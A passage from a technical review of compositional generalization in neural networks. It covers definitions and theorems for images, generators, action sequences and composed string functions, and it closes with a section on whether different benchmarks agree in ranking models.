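1. C and the true and learned component functions are differentiable, C is Lipschitz (its output changes at a bounded rate as the canvases change), and the component functions are continuous.
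2. P has compositional support with respect to Q.
3. P has sufficient support, which means that the training images reveal how every part of each object's canvas affects the result.
4. The true and learned component functions agree on at least one training example.

The proof works with rates of change. By the chain rule, the effect of z_k on the image equals the effect of z_k on its canvas multiplied by the effect of that canvas on the image. The training data give the overall effect, and C is known, so one can solve for the effect of z_k on its canvas. With the example in the fourth condition as a starting point, these rates determine the component function everywhere it is needed, because every object in the test occurs in training. In practice, the models generalized without any known starting point.

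### What occlusion changes

The third condition becomes the difficult one to meet when one object can hide another. Suppose the front object has its base form, a triangle in the bottom left corner, whenever the back object varies. Training then includes every back object, so compositional support holds, but the part of each back object behind the triangle is never visible. A test image with the front object elsewhere reveals that part, for which the model had no training signal.

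Wiedemer and colleagues express the remedy as a condition on the derivatives of C. For each value of component k, there must be a finite set P′ of training examples that share this value and satisfy

rank Σ_{p ∈ P′} ∂C/∂φ_k (φ(p)) = M,

where M is the number of pixel values on the component's canvas. If an object's pixel is hidden, changing it leaves the image unchanged, and the derivative has a column of zeros. Adding up several examples fills the column as long as the pixel is visible in one of them. In the two-object case, a second base position for the front object is enough, provided the two positions don't overlap.

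The same problem arises with factors of a single object. A circle looks the same at every angle, so a model cannot learn about rotation from images of circles. In another experiment, the training images showed different rotations only under a blur strong enough to make every shape look round, and the model did not learn to rotate shapes.

To test the theorem, Wiedemer and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct 100,000 images of two objects from the objects' properties. The compositional model had one network for each object and a fixed overlay function that closely resembled the true one. The ordinary model was a single network of about the same size. The table gives R², where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and anything below 0 is worse than always producing the average image.

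| Training images | Model | Familiar combinations | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| random pairs | ordinary | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| one object in a base form | ordinary | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| one object in a base form | compositional | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| the same, with some objects never shown | compositional | 0.954 | 0.895 |
| objects similar, with enough variation | compositional | 0.954 | 0.945 |
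| objects so similar that parts stay hidden | compositional | 0.867 | 0.589 |

The ordinary network could draw all the pairs when it was trained on a random sample of them, so lack of capacity did not cause its failure in the second row. The last row shows the effect of occlusion.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A version of the compositional model that used transparency broke the third condition for every possible training set, yet it scored 0.979 on all combinations. A more serious limitation is that the model receives the composition function C in advance. An engineer can write down a simple rule like overlaying objects, but Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that in language the function is unknown and a model has to learn it. For example, a network trained on SCAN must learn what "twice" does.

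### Recognizing unseen combinations

In most experiments, the network sees only labeled pictures and is not given the factors or the combination rule. Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models this way on six datasets, ranging from simple synthetic shapes to photographs. They varied c while keeping the numbers of training images and training combinations fixed, and counted an answer as correct only if every attribute was right.

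Almost every model was perfect on familiar combinations, and none generalized properly when c was 0. Above 0, accuracy mostly rose with c. On two of the datasets, dSprites and Shapes3D, most models scored close to 100% with c above 1 but struggled with c = 1. Earlier studies had used different values of c without comparing them, which may explain some of their disagreements. Models pretrained on ordinary photographs generally did worse than those trained from scratch.

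Giving each attribute its own network helped most, with an average improvement of 21.38% over the best standard architecture, but it increased the number of parameters by 300–600%. Separating only the first layer and sharing the rest adds 6.4–16%. On I-RAVEN, a dataset of abstract puzzle figures, accuracy was 11.3% for a standard network, 66.2% for the partly separate design and 76.1% for fully separate networks. On Cars3D it was 33.9%, 43.9% and 46.7%. Separation keeps errors about color from changing the part of the network that detects shape. But the shape detector still receives colored pixels, so it can learn that blue things are never circles.

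Uselis and colleagues tested whether more data would solve the problem. In their design, two factors each have n values, and each value appears in k training combinations, so training covers n × k of the n² possible combinations. Other properties, such as position, vary freely and are unlabeled. With n = 3 and k = 2, which withholds three of the nine combinations, networks were almost perfect on seen combinations, but accuracy dropped by 27–95% on unseen ones. The drop was about 78% for recognizing colored handwritten digits. In every dataset, though, accuracy on at least one factor fell by only 3–17%. The researchers picked the best version of each network by its score on the test set, which biases these results in the networks' favor.

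They then gave the networks up to four times as many images, with n = 3 and k = 1, and accuracy on unseen combinations still fell by 60–80%. This result is less informative than it looks, because with k = 1 every red object in training might be a circle. The labels "red" and "circle" would then always occur together, and the networks could not learn from any number of such images which label refers to the color. Sethi and colleagues found no consistent gain from extra images of the same combinations. Their finding is stronger evidence because their training data usually paired each value with several others.

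Accuracy rose as training covered more combinations. It was at chance level when training covered less than 10% of the grid, and it exceeded 90% on most datasets when coverage was above 75%. Adding new values to each factor also helped, even when the total number of images stayed the same.

The proof that two combinations per value are enough when a network's color and shape vectors add up relies on the same arithmetic as the two-object canvas:

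v(blue circle) = v(red circle) + v(blue square) − v(red square).

With k = 2, steps like this can reach every empty cell as long as the seen cells form one connected chain. The formal result also requires the 2n color and shape vectors to span 2n − 1 dimensions. Uselis and colleagues tried the method on pretrained vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2. The best model exceeded 90% on at least one factor in every dataset, but no model was perfect. CLIP was best with colors and DINOv2 with shapes, which suggests that their vectors only partly have this additive form. Whether a network needs such vectors to generalize is a separate question.

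### Drawing unseen combinations

A classifier is given the whole image, but a generator has to produce it, including whatever the labels leave open. Many different pictures would usually be correct, so formal definitions for generation compare distributions. In *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a model generalizes compositionally if it matches p(x|d), the true distribution of images x given a description d, for the training descriptions and also for a strictly larger set. Experiments typically check only whether each generated image has the requested properties, which is a weaker condition.

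Sethi and colleagues measured this for diffusion models while varying the share of combinations included in training. The table shows percent accuracy on unseen combinations for one factor of each pair.

| Pair of factors | Factor scored | 25% seen | 50% seen | 75% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| color and shape | shape | 93.2 | 98.0 | 100 |
| position and shape | shape | 12.9 | 54.6 | 100 |
| size and shape | size | 26.2 | 50.5 | 72.3 |
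| color and count | count | 38.2 | 37.7 | 97.4 |
| position and rotation | rotation | 5.6 | 73.8 | 100 |

When training included a quarter of the combinations, models drew the right shape 93.2% of the time if shape varied with color, but 12.9% if it varied with position. The grids have different numbers of values, so the comparison is rough, but a single score for "shape" would clearly mean little. Factors that are independent in the rendering program can also become linked in the network. In one model, an unfamiliar position lowered accuracy on familiar shapes from 100% to 32%.

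Scenes with several objects are harder. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) built three ten-by-ten grids, which pair the color of a sphere with the color of a cube, a color with a number of spheres, and a color with the direction from one sphere to another. They withheld up to 80 of the 100 combinations, leaving as few as two per value, and trained on 10,000 to 100,000 images.

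Accuracy on unseen combinations fell in all three grids as more combinations were withheld from training. Larger training sets helped but did not remove the decline. Accuracy fell least for colors and most for directions. Wrong numbers were usually off by one and wrong colors were usually close to the correct one, while wrong directions showed no clear pattern. In a more realistic version with everyday objects that could hide each other, models often drew only one kind of object when asked for two that had never appeared together in training.

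Model design matters as well as the data. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* emphasizes continuous training objectives, and finds that models that receive only some of the factors as input during training generalize less well.

*Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* proves that a network can, in principle, generate combinations of changes that it never saw together in training. In the paper's model, hidden factors follow a normal distribution, and an unknown function turns them into data, with some noise. The training data shift the average of only one factor at a time. As the amount of data grows, the distribution that the trained network generates for any combination of shifts converges to the true one. The paper measures the gap between the two by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how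 far the samples of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions, and the paper includes no experiments. One assumption is that different factor settings always produce data that differ by at least a fixed proportion. Occlusion violates this, because moving a completely hidden object doesn't change the picture. Another is that the data have only as many dimensions as there are factors, but an image has thousands of pixels. The result also falls outside the definition of Camposampiero and colleagues, because a normal distribution gives some probability to every region.

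### Concepts that affect each other

In the two-object example, each object looks the same whatever accompanies it, apart from the parts that are hidden. In many real combinations, one concept changes how another looks. A peacock eating rice, for example, lowers its head and pecks. Kong and colleagues criticize earlier theories, including work by Wiedemer and colleagues, for limiting concepts to additive effects on pixels. The 2023 theorem is broader because it covers occlusion, but it requires C to be known. If we already knew a function that could turn any bird and any food into a scene of eating, most of the problem would be solved.

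Kong and colleagues instead describe images using a hierarchy of variables. The words of a description determine high-level concepts such as "peacock", which determine lower-level ones such as "beak" and "colorful tail", and so on down to the pixels. Each variable depends on a few variables one level up, called its parents, and on random variation. A person who has never seen a peacock eat rice can imagine it after seeing a chicken do so, because both birds have beaks and their beaks interact with rice in the same way.

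Their theorem turns this into a condition. A new description d is within reach if, for every variable z in the hierarchy, some training description d̃ satisfies

supp(Pa(z) | d) ⊆ supp(Pa(z) | d̃),

where Pa(z) stands for the parents of z. In other words, training must already have shown each small mechanism with the inputs it will need. A different d̃ can serve for each variable, so the pecking can come from the chicken and the tail from a peacock that was not eating. The fewer parents each variable has, the easier the condition is to meet.

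This allows for interaction, but the difficulty is now in choosing the concepts, since the analogy works only if "beak" is a unit in the hierarchy. Kong and colleagues prove that one can recover the hierarchy from text and images under further assumptions. For example, no concept may directly influence another on the same level, and the image must preserve all the information in the concepts. The second assumption again excludes objects that are completely hidden.

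The experimental support is indirect. The experiment used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, modified to use the general description in the early steps and detailed descriptions in the later ones, and to keep the image regions for different concepts apart. The modified version scored 79.28 on DPG-Bench, a set of 1,065 complex prompts, while the original scored 63.18. But the modified version also had a stronger text encoder and additional training data. Without the step-by-step descriptions, its score for relations between objects was 86.29 instead of 86.82. DPG-Bench also doesn't control whether the combinations in its prompts appeared in the generator's training data, so it can't show that any of them were new.

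### Length and depth

In the standard setup for images, every picture has one color, one shape and one size, so the number of possible combinations is the number of colors times the number of shapes times the number of sizes. This setup has no rule for nesting like the one in COGS, where a phrase can contain another phrase of the same kind and a small grammar can therefore generate sentences of any length and depth. Even the hierarchy of Kong and colleagues has a fixed number of levels, and the theorem of Wiedemer and colleagues assumes a fixed number of objects.

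Systematicity does have a counterpart in images. "A black sphere and a red cube" contains the same concepts as "a red sphere and a black cube", much as "John loves Mary" contains the same words as "Mary loves John". Both scenes have the same colors and shapes, so a description has to attach each color to an object to distinguish them.

The nearest equivalent to productivity in images is drawing more objects than any training image contained. Researchers disagree about how to classify this. Sethi and colleagues treat the number of objects as a factor like any other, so if a model trained on two to seven circles is asked for eight, it is being asked for a value it did not see in training. Their models averaged 52.5% on numbers outside the training range, and results varied widely between training runs.

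In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) calls the same kind of test "length generalization". At each step, a diffusion model estimates how every pixel should change. In the models that could draw more objects than they had trained on, this estimate depended on only a few pixels and a few parts of the request. The models that failed lacked this property, and one of them succeeded after Bradley built it in. However, Jeong and colleagues point out that the model relies on explicit spatial information in the request. It therefore has less to work out than a reader of a longer sentence, who has to find both the structure and the meaning.

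## How is it defined for programs and action sequences?

In a program or a plan, the concepts are operations such as "sort" or "turn left", and the combination rule is usually to carry them out one after another. Unlike with color and shape, order matters here, because each operation works on what the previous one produced. For example, sorting a list and then keeping its first three items generally gives a different result from keeping the first three and then sorting them.

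### Acting in a scene

In SCAN, a command always means the same sequence of actions. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN, in which the meaning depends on a scene. A network receives a command and a description of a small grid with objects on it, and has to produce the actions that carry out the command there. The same circle can be "the small circle" in one scene and "the big circle" in another, and a heavy object needs two pushes where a light one needs one.

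Their network scored 97.7% on new scenes with familiar kinds of commands. When the target lay to the southwest, it scored 0%, although its training included walking south and walking west. It often reached the right row or column and then failed to turn. It scored 22.7% on commands to pull something "while spinning", even though "pull" and "while spinning" each occurred in more than 66,000 training examples. But it scored 92.5% when it had to push a heavy square that it had only pulled in training. *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) found that a general-purpose transformer did well on most of these tests.

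Research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting, produced a more mathematical definition. Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling*, studied models that predict what an action will do to a scene with several objects. Let T̂(s′ | s, a) be the predicted probability that action a turns scene s into scene s′, and let σ be an operation that replaces some objects with others. A model generalizes compositionally if, for every replacement,

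T̂(s′ | s, a) = T̂(σ.s′ | σ.s, σ.a).

The average difference between the two sides is the model's "equivariance error". A model can have a low error and still predict badly. For example, a model that always predicts that nothing will move has an error of zero, because it treats every object alike. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues used a more familiar test, measuring prediction errors on scenes with new sets of objects, each of which had appeared in training.

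In this definition, objects are still what is being combined. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that compositional generalization can also involve combining functions or tasks, and that researchers have not agreed on how to define the broader idea of combinatorial generalization.

### Unseen sequences of functions

The most detailed study of this second kind is by Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They start with a set of functions, which they call modules. A composition of length k applies k of them in order:

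y = fₖ(… f₂(f₁(x)) …).

The network receives the names of the functions in order, followed by the input string x. The definition requires that no sequence of functions occur in both training and test, the same condition of non-overlapping supports that Camposampiero and colleagues apply to images. The input strings come from the same distribution in training and test, so only the sequences are new. Pruthi and colleagues call this "task-based" generalization because each sequence maps inputs to outputs differently and so amounts to a separate task.

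Small transformers were trained in two ways. A "direct" model learned only from the final outputs. A "step-by-step" model also saw the output of each function during training, and had to produce these intermediate results itself in the test.

Their simpler dataset, called "uniform", has six functions, each of which replaces every letter with another according to a random one-to-one table. No function occurs twice in a sequence, so there are 30 sequences of two functions and 720 of all six. Models were trained on 80% of the sequences and tested on the rest. Direct models scored at least 90% on new strings when the sequence was familiar, but exactly zero on unseen sequences of every length from two to six. A transformer with four times as many layers showed the same pattern, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect.

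The training data usually determine the correct output for a test sequence, even though a direct model never sees any function on its own. Suppose the test sequence is "A, then B", and training includes "A, then D", "C, then D" and "C, then B". Because the tables are one-to-one, each of these sequences can be undone. Doing "A, then D", undoing "C, then D" and doing "C, then B" leaves A followed by B. The same cancellation gave the missing picture in the example with two canvases. A learner that assumed each function does the same thing in every position could use it, but the direct models did not learn it.

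Other experiments suggest that training without intermediate steps does not always lead to zero accuracy. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a transformer trained on pairs of operations on six-digit binary numbers, with one of the 49 possible pairs left out. Removing the intermediate steps roughly halved accuracy on the missing pair. These operations are much more alike than random tables are. For example, NAND gives the opposite of AND in every digit, so the missing pair may resemble pairs the network has seen.

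### When different sequences do the same thing

Pruthi and colleagues argue that such resemblances explain most of the success of direct models. They call two sequences F and F′ equivalent over a set of inputs S if

F(x) = F′(x) for all x in S.

Their main example uses three functions on strings. "Filter" keeps only the vowels, "mode" returns the most frequent letter, and "sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order. For "banana", filtering gives "aaa", the mode of that is "a", and sorting changes nothing. Taking the mode first, then sorting and filtering, also gives "a". The two sequences agree whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel, but on "pepper" the first gives "e" and the second gives nothing, because its filter removes the "p". A network that has learned the first sequence could therefore produce the right output for the second on many inputs without having learned what any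 of the three functions does.

The random tables provide a control, because no two sequences of them computed the same function. To introduce equivalences, Pruthi and colleagues added an "identity" function that returns its input unchanged. A sequence of six tables and one identity function computes the same result wherever the identity function is placed, so these sequences form groups of seven equivalents. With a random split, direct models became nearly perfect on unseen sequences.

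The score seems to overstate how well the models understood the task. They could handle the other arrangements only after seeing at least four or five of the seven in training. A learner that had worked out that the identity function does nothing would need fewer.

The second dataset, "diverse", has six ordinary string functions: sort, filter, mode, shift (which replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet), concatenate (which joins two strings) and union (which joins them but drops repeated letters). Its equivalences arise without an identity function. For example, concatenate and union give the same result if no letter is repeated.

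To find the equivalences, Pruthi and colleagues ran every sequence on 1,000 random inputs. They linked two sequences if their outputs matched on at least 1% of the inputs, and treated all sequences joined by a chain of links as one class. The 720 sequences of six functions fell into just 14 classes. They then varied the share of test sequences that had a member of their class in training:

| Test sequences with a class member in training | Accuracy of direct models |
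|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

A threshold of 1% is very low. Two sequences in the same class might agree on almost no inputs, or on none at all if only a chain connects them. Pruthi and colleagues chose it so that the condition with no shared classes would exclude even weak resemblances, and they repeated the experiment with higher thresholds:

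| Agreement needed to link two sequences | Accuracy, no classes shared | Accuracy, all classes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

Copying similar sequences could account for nearly all of the networks' success in the middle column, without any recombination. A learner could answer each unseen sequence by running the most similar sequence it knows. When no classes are shared at the 75% threshold, no known sequence agrees with the new one on more than about 75% of inputs, so this learner could score at most about 75%. The networks scored 68%. They also stayed below the corresponding limit at the 25%, 50% and 95% thresholds, and exceeded it only slightly at 1%.

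### How well training covers each function

A direct model's score also depends on where each function appeared in training. Pruthi and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the shares p of items in the test with their shares q in training:

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

Position-wise divergence compares how often each function appears in each position in the training and test sequences, then averages the result over the positions. Pairwise divergence compares how often each function directly follows each other function. Suppose "sort" comes first in 10% of training sequences and 50% of test sequences. If we group all the other functions together, the divergence for the first position is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. If "sort" never came first in training, the divergence would be infinite.

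Accuracy fell steadily as position-wise divergence rose, for both direct and step-by-step models. It fell faster on the diverse dataset, which Pruthi and colleagues attribute to shortcuts that equivalences encourage. Part of the decline occurred because making the training sample more uneven also reduced the number of different sequences in it, from 360 to as few as 50. After they corrected for this, the effect of coverage on the diverse dataset was smaller but still substantial.

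Pairwise divergence is close to the compound divergence that Keysers and colleagues used for CFQ. The CFQ test is meant to contain unfamiliar pairings, but here they are a separate obstacle that can make a model fail for reasons other than the newness of the whole sequence. The effect of an unfamiliar pair can't be separated from that of a new sequence when the sequence has only two functions, because the pair is the whole sequence. Only longer sequences can be new while every neighboring pair is familiar.

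Coverage matters most for the step-by-step models, because they otherwise do so well. They were accurate when the number of functions in the test was close to the number in training, and much less accurate when it was further away and functions appeared in positions they had rarely or never occupied. They also sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate ones on the diverse dataset, but never on the uniform dataset, which has no equivalences. Training on intermediate steps therefore makes shortcuts less useful but does not rule them out.

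To see whether equivalence matters for real programs, Pruthi and colleagues took nine problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, each with six correct solutions, and fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B to predict what a program will output. Accuracy on held-out solutions rose substantially when four of a problem's six solutions were in the training data, but hardly changed when none were. Replacing function names with random strings made no difference, so the model had not simply linked a name to an answer.

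This is weaker evidence than the experiments with strings. Two solutions to the same problem often share many steps as well as computing the same function, and a model may benefit from either similarity. Performance also improved on a few problems that had no solutions in training. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control length, order or coverage, and do not claim that equivalence is the only cause.

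### Does a new combination have to compute a new function?

Pruthi and colleagues conclude from these results that researchers should redefine "unseen". The usual definition is syntactic: a sequence is unseen if it did not occur in training. They propose a functional definition, in which a sequence is unseen only if no training sequence maps inputs to outputs in the same way.

The functional definition is clearly better for designing tests. In the experiment with the identity function, the direct models generalize almost perfectly under the syntactic definition, but this apparent success disappears under the functional definition, which excludes those test items. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that many earlier positive results for direct models may have the same explanation. Some newer designs guard against part of the problem. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) puts all reorderings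 of a given set of string functions in the same part of the split, so a network can't benefit from learning "shift, then sort" before being tested on "sort, then shift". But this does not catch equivalences between sequences of different functions, such as one with concatenate and another with union.

Taken literally, the functional definition doesn't remove every shortcut either. It treats two sequences as the same function only if they agree on all inputs, so a sequence that matches a known one on 94% of inputs counts as new, even though a network could score 94% on it by copying the known one. Functional novelty should be measured by degree, as novelty is in CFQ, and any cutoff will be somewhat arbitrary.

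The more serious problem is that the definition also excludes some real successes. In SCAN, "jump and jump" and "jump twice" both produce JUMP JUMP. Suppose a learner has seen "jump and jump" but knows "twice" only from commands with other verbs. If it carries out "jump twice" correctly, it has combined two familiar words in a new way. But the output is the same as for "jump and jump", so by the functional standard it has done nothing new. The same applies to someone who reads an unfamiliar program line by line and realizes that it sorts a list. This person has worked out what the program does from its parts, and it seems wrong to withhold credit because other programs also sort lists.

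Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *EquiBench* that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two do the same thing. The best of the 17 language models they tested judged 78% of pairs correctly, and models tended to call two programs different when their structures differed a great deal. The difficulty of recognizing equivalent programs also makes the functional definition harder to apply. For short string functions, researchers can compare outputs on a thousand inputs, but for programs in general there may be no way to find out whether a test item is new.

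More recent models do better, but the ability remains distinct from running a program. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, gave five models 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two invented languages. One language reverses the conditions in loops and "if" statements, so habits from ordinary programming are misleading. The models had to prove each pair equivalent in a form that software could check. Without feedback, the share of acceptable proofs ranged from 36% to 94% across models. Qwen3.8-27B correctly predicted the outputs of both programs for over 90% of the pairs but produced the fewest acceptable proofs. When the models could revise their proofs in response to errors the software reported, the two strongest exceeded 97%.

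These proofs require a model to work out how the parts of two unfamiliar programs fit together. If one program in each pair had been in the training data, the other would have counted as already seen under the functional definition, however different the two looked.

So it seems better to keep the syntactic definition of an unseen combination and use equivalence to check why a model succeeds. If a model succeeds only on sequences that resemble known ones, the resemblance probably explains its success. If it also succeeds on sequences that compute new functions, there is no reason to discount its success on the others. This approach would give the step-by-step models credit on both datasets wherever their intermediate answers are right, and give the direct models almost none.

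### Finding the sequence yourself

In all the experiments with string functions, the input names the functions and their order. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, consider this one of three simplifications that make existing benchmarks too easy. They call such tasks "action-explicit" and include SCAN and COGS among them. The second simplification is "elemental composition", in which each action has its own effect and hardly interacts with the others. The third is relying on longer sequences as the main evidence of generalization.

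Their own task, TranSGrid, avoids all three. A network receives two six-by-six boards of digits and has to find actions that turn one into the other. It can shift a row or column by one place, swap neighboring rows or columns, or rotate a block of four cells, which gives 86 different moves on a board of this size. Any sequence that produces the target board counts as correct, even if it isn't the one that generated the puzzle.

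The puzzles are hard because the actions overlap. If you rotate a block, then the block that overlaps it on the right, and then rotate the first block back, only four cells end up in new places. It is hard to tell from the final board that three rotations took place. Qi and colleagues wrote twelve short routines of this kind and built many of their puzzles from them.

They trained seven transformers on 30 million examples whose reference solutions had one to nine actions. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that the largest transformer solved with one attempt and with eight.

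| Test | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary held-out puzzles | 79.6 | 80.2 |
| TranSGrid, all | 55.3 | 61.6 |
| TranSGrid, 1–4 actions | 95.9 | 98.4 |
| TranSGrid, 5–8 actions | 54.3 | 65.2 |
| TranSGrid, 9–12 actions | 15.8 | 21.3 |
| TranSGrid, actions mostly kept apart | 78.4 | 79.9 |
| TranSGrid, all but the last action given | 65.3 | 78.4 |

The 15.8% on the hardest part is partly due to length, because most of those puzzles need more actions than any in training. The result for five to eight actions is better evidence about compositional generalization, since training fully covered those lengths and the network still solved only about half of the puzzles.

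Both the ordinary puzzles and TranSGrid include new action sequences. With 86 moves there are about 4.7 billion sequences of five actions, so 30 million training examples can include less than 1% of them. Most of the longer ordinary puzzles must therefore come from unseen sequences, and by the syntactic definition the network had already generalized compositionally on many of them. TranSGrid adds interactions that make the solution hard to discover.

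Qi and colleagues then restored two of the simplifications separately. In one version, the actions worked on different parts of the board, except in puzzles with ten or more actions, which were left unchanged. The largest model did about as well on this version as on ordinary puzzles. In the other version, the model received every action of the reference solution except the last. They conclude that either change alone restores performance to roughly the ordinary level.

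For the second version, this is true only with eight attempts. With one attempt, the largest model gained just ten points, although it had only one action left to find. This suggests that planning is not its only difficulty. To find the last action, it must work out what the board looks like after all the earlier ones, and it often seems unable to do so. It may also be at a disadvantage because it has to finish a solution it might not have chosen.

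The first version also changes more than one thing. Its actions don't overlap, so they no longer interact, and each leaves a visible trace, which makes the plan easier to infer. The experiments show that overlapping actions make the task much harder, but they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from learning how the actions interact and how much comes from searching for a plan.

### Is planning part of compositional generalization?

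Some researchers include planning in compositional generalization. In *ExeDec*, Shi, Hong and colleagues (2023) studied systems that must write a program to fit example inputs and outputs. Given that [5, 3, −4] should become [9, 16, 25], for instance, a system might write a program that squares the numbers and then sorts them. They define five kinds of compositional generalization for this setting: writing longer programs than in training, mixing operations from groups seen only separately, using the groups in a new order, putting a new operation into a larger program, and extending an operation by analogy with similar ones.

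In all five, the system has to find the program. Shi and colleagues describe breaking a task into parts as "essentially planning", and their method first predicts what the data should look like after the next step, then writes code to produce that result. On the tests of compositional generalization, it was two to four times as accurate as an ordinary transformer. The improvement was much smaller on problems like those in training, which suggests that breaking a task into parts is especially useful when the combination is new.

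Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, also treat new chains of familiar reasoning steps as a form of compositional generalization, which they call "rule composition". They trained systems on number puzzles such as Sudoku. A system trained only to get from the picture to the final solution failed to generalize, while one that also learned to improve its answer step by step succeeded. They conclude that reasoning is a distinct ability that needs its own training objective. Their results support separating reasoning from recognizing symbols, but they did not compare finding a plan with carrying one out. Some of their other tests use digits or rules absent from training, so they involve unknown concepts as well as new combinations.

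There is good reason to count planning as compositional generalization. In images, the term already covers both generating a picture from labels and inferring labels from a picture. Inferring actions from two boards resembles the second task, because the network is given a result and has to recover the concepts that produced it.

But in the picture, the color and the shape are both visible, while overlapping actions can erase each other's effects. Recovering the actions may require a long search, and a learner can fail at this even if it understands the combinations perfectly. Someone might know what every turn of a Rubik's Cube does, and correctly predict the result of any sequence of turns, without being able to solve the cube. It would be odd to say that this person can't combine familiar turns in new ways.

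For this reason, planning seems better described as a further ability that depends on compositional generalization. The definition by Zhao and colleagues already excludes planning, since it covers only predictions about what actions will do. A benchmark like TranSGrid could measure the two separately by also asking the network to predict the final board after an unseen sequence of actions. A network that predicted the board correctly but could not find the sequence would have a problem with search. If the network got the board wrong, we could learn much less about its ability to plan from its failure to find a plan.

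## Do tests built on different definitions agree?

The tests for language, images and programs are all presented as measures of compositional generalization. If they measure the same ability, a model that beats another on one test should usually beat it on the others. Social scientists say a test has construct validity when it measures the concept it is meant to measure.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two kinds of evidence that a test measures what it is meant to measure. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability agree. For example, a language model that is above average on one mathematics test should be above average on another. Discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities agree less. Without it, agreement between tests of the same ability might only show that some models are better at everything. Benchmark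 designers rarely check either kind, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles, calls for better practices.

### How to measure agreement

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, made this check for compositional generalization. They measured "concurrence", the correlation between the scores that the same models get on two tests. They mainly used Kendall's τ, which compares the models two at a time:

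τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose four invented models get these scores:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 35 |
| B | 70 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 20 |
| D | 30 | 25 |

Four models make six pairs. Both tests rank A and B above C and D, so they agree on the order of four pairs. They disagree on the order of A and B and of C and D, so τ = (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. Identical rankings would give 1, reversed rankings would give −1, and unrelated rankings give values around 0. Without ties, the share of pairs on which the tests agree is (1 + τ)/2, which is two thirds here.

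Only the order matters, so D's five-point lead over C on the second test counts as a reversal just as much as a fifty-point lead would.

### Six approaches and 18 splits

Sun and colleagues compared six modeling approaches on the datasets SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider. Two of the approaches, BART and T5, are language models pretrained on large amounts of text. The other four learned only from the training part of each split. They were a transformer, two kinds of LSTM, and Neural-BTG, a system designed for compositional tasks. GeoQuery and Spider contain questions written by people, which the model has to turn into database queries. GeoQuery covers US geography, and Spider covers many subjects.

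The 18 splits follow eight strategies, such as holding out the longest examples or whole templates. The average concurrence between two splits was 0.22, which means they agreed on which of two models was better about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. To see how much of the disagreement came from randomness in training, Sun and colleagues compared each split with itself across training runs and found an average concurrence of 0.76. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, the study's threshold for high concurrence.

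Five of those ten pairs include a random split. For instance, the random split of GeoQuery had a concurrence of 0.84 with the template split of Spider. This is evidence against discriminant validity, because a random split is supposed to measure in-distribution performance.

The scores show how much the choice of test can matter. The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent, ignoring harmless differences in spacing.

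| Test | LSTM | Two-way LSTM | Transformer | BART | T5 | Neural-BTG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 94.9 | 12.3 |
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| SCAN, length | 15.3 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| COGS, all 21 groups | 21.3 | 14.8 | 56.1 | 78.6 | 82.9 | 2.8 |
| GeoQuery, templates | 46.5 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 77.1 | 91.0 | 53.5 |

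BART came close to T5 on COGS, yet it scored 0.4% on the "jump" split of SCAN, where T5 scored 95%. BART had learned the SCAN task itself, since it scored 99.1% on the random split. Someone who tested BART only on COGS would conclude that it generalizes compositionally, which is the opposite of what the "jump" split suggests. Neural-BTG's low SCAN scores are less informative, because it also failed the random split.

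### The data matter more than the definition

Sun and colleagues first checked whether synthetic data explained the disagreement. Splits of the two human-written datasets, GeoQuery and Spider, had an average concurrence of 0.54 with each other, compared with 0.22 for splits of the two synthetic datasets, SCAN and COGS, and 0.19 for mixed pairs. However, human authorship may not be the reason, because GeoQuery and Spider also both require database queries and have the same four kinds of split, while SCAN and COGS differ from each other in both task and kinds of split.

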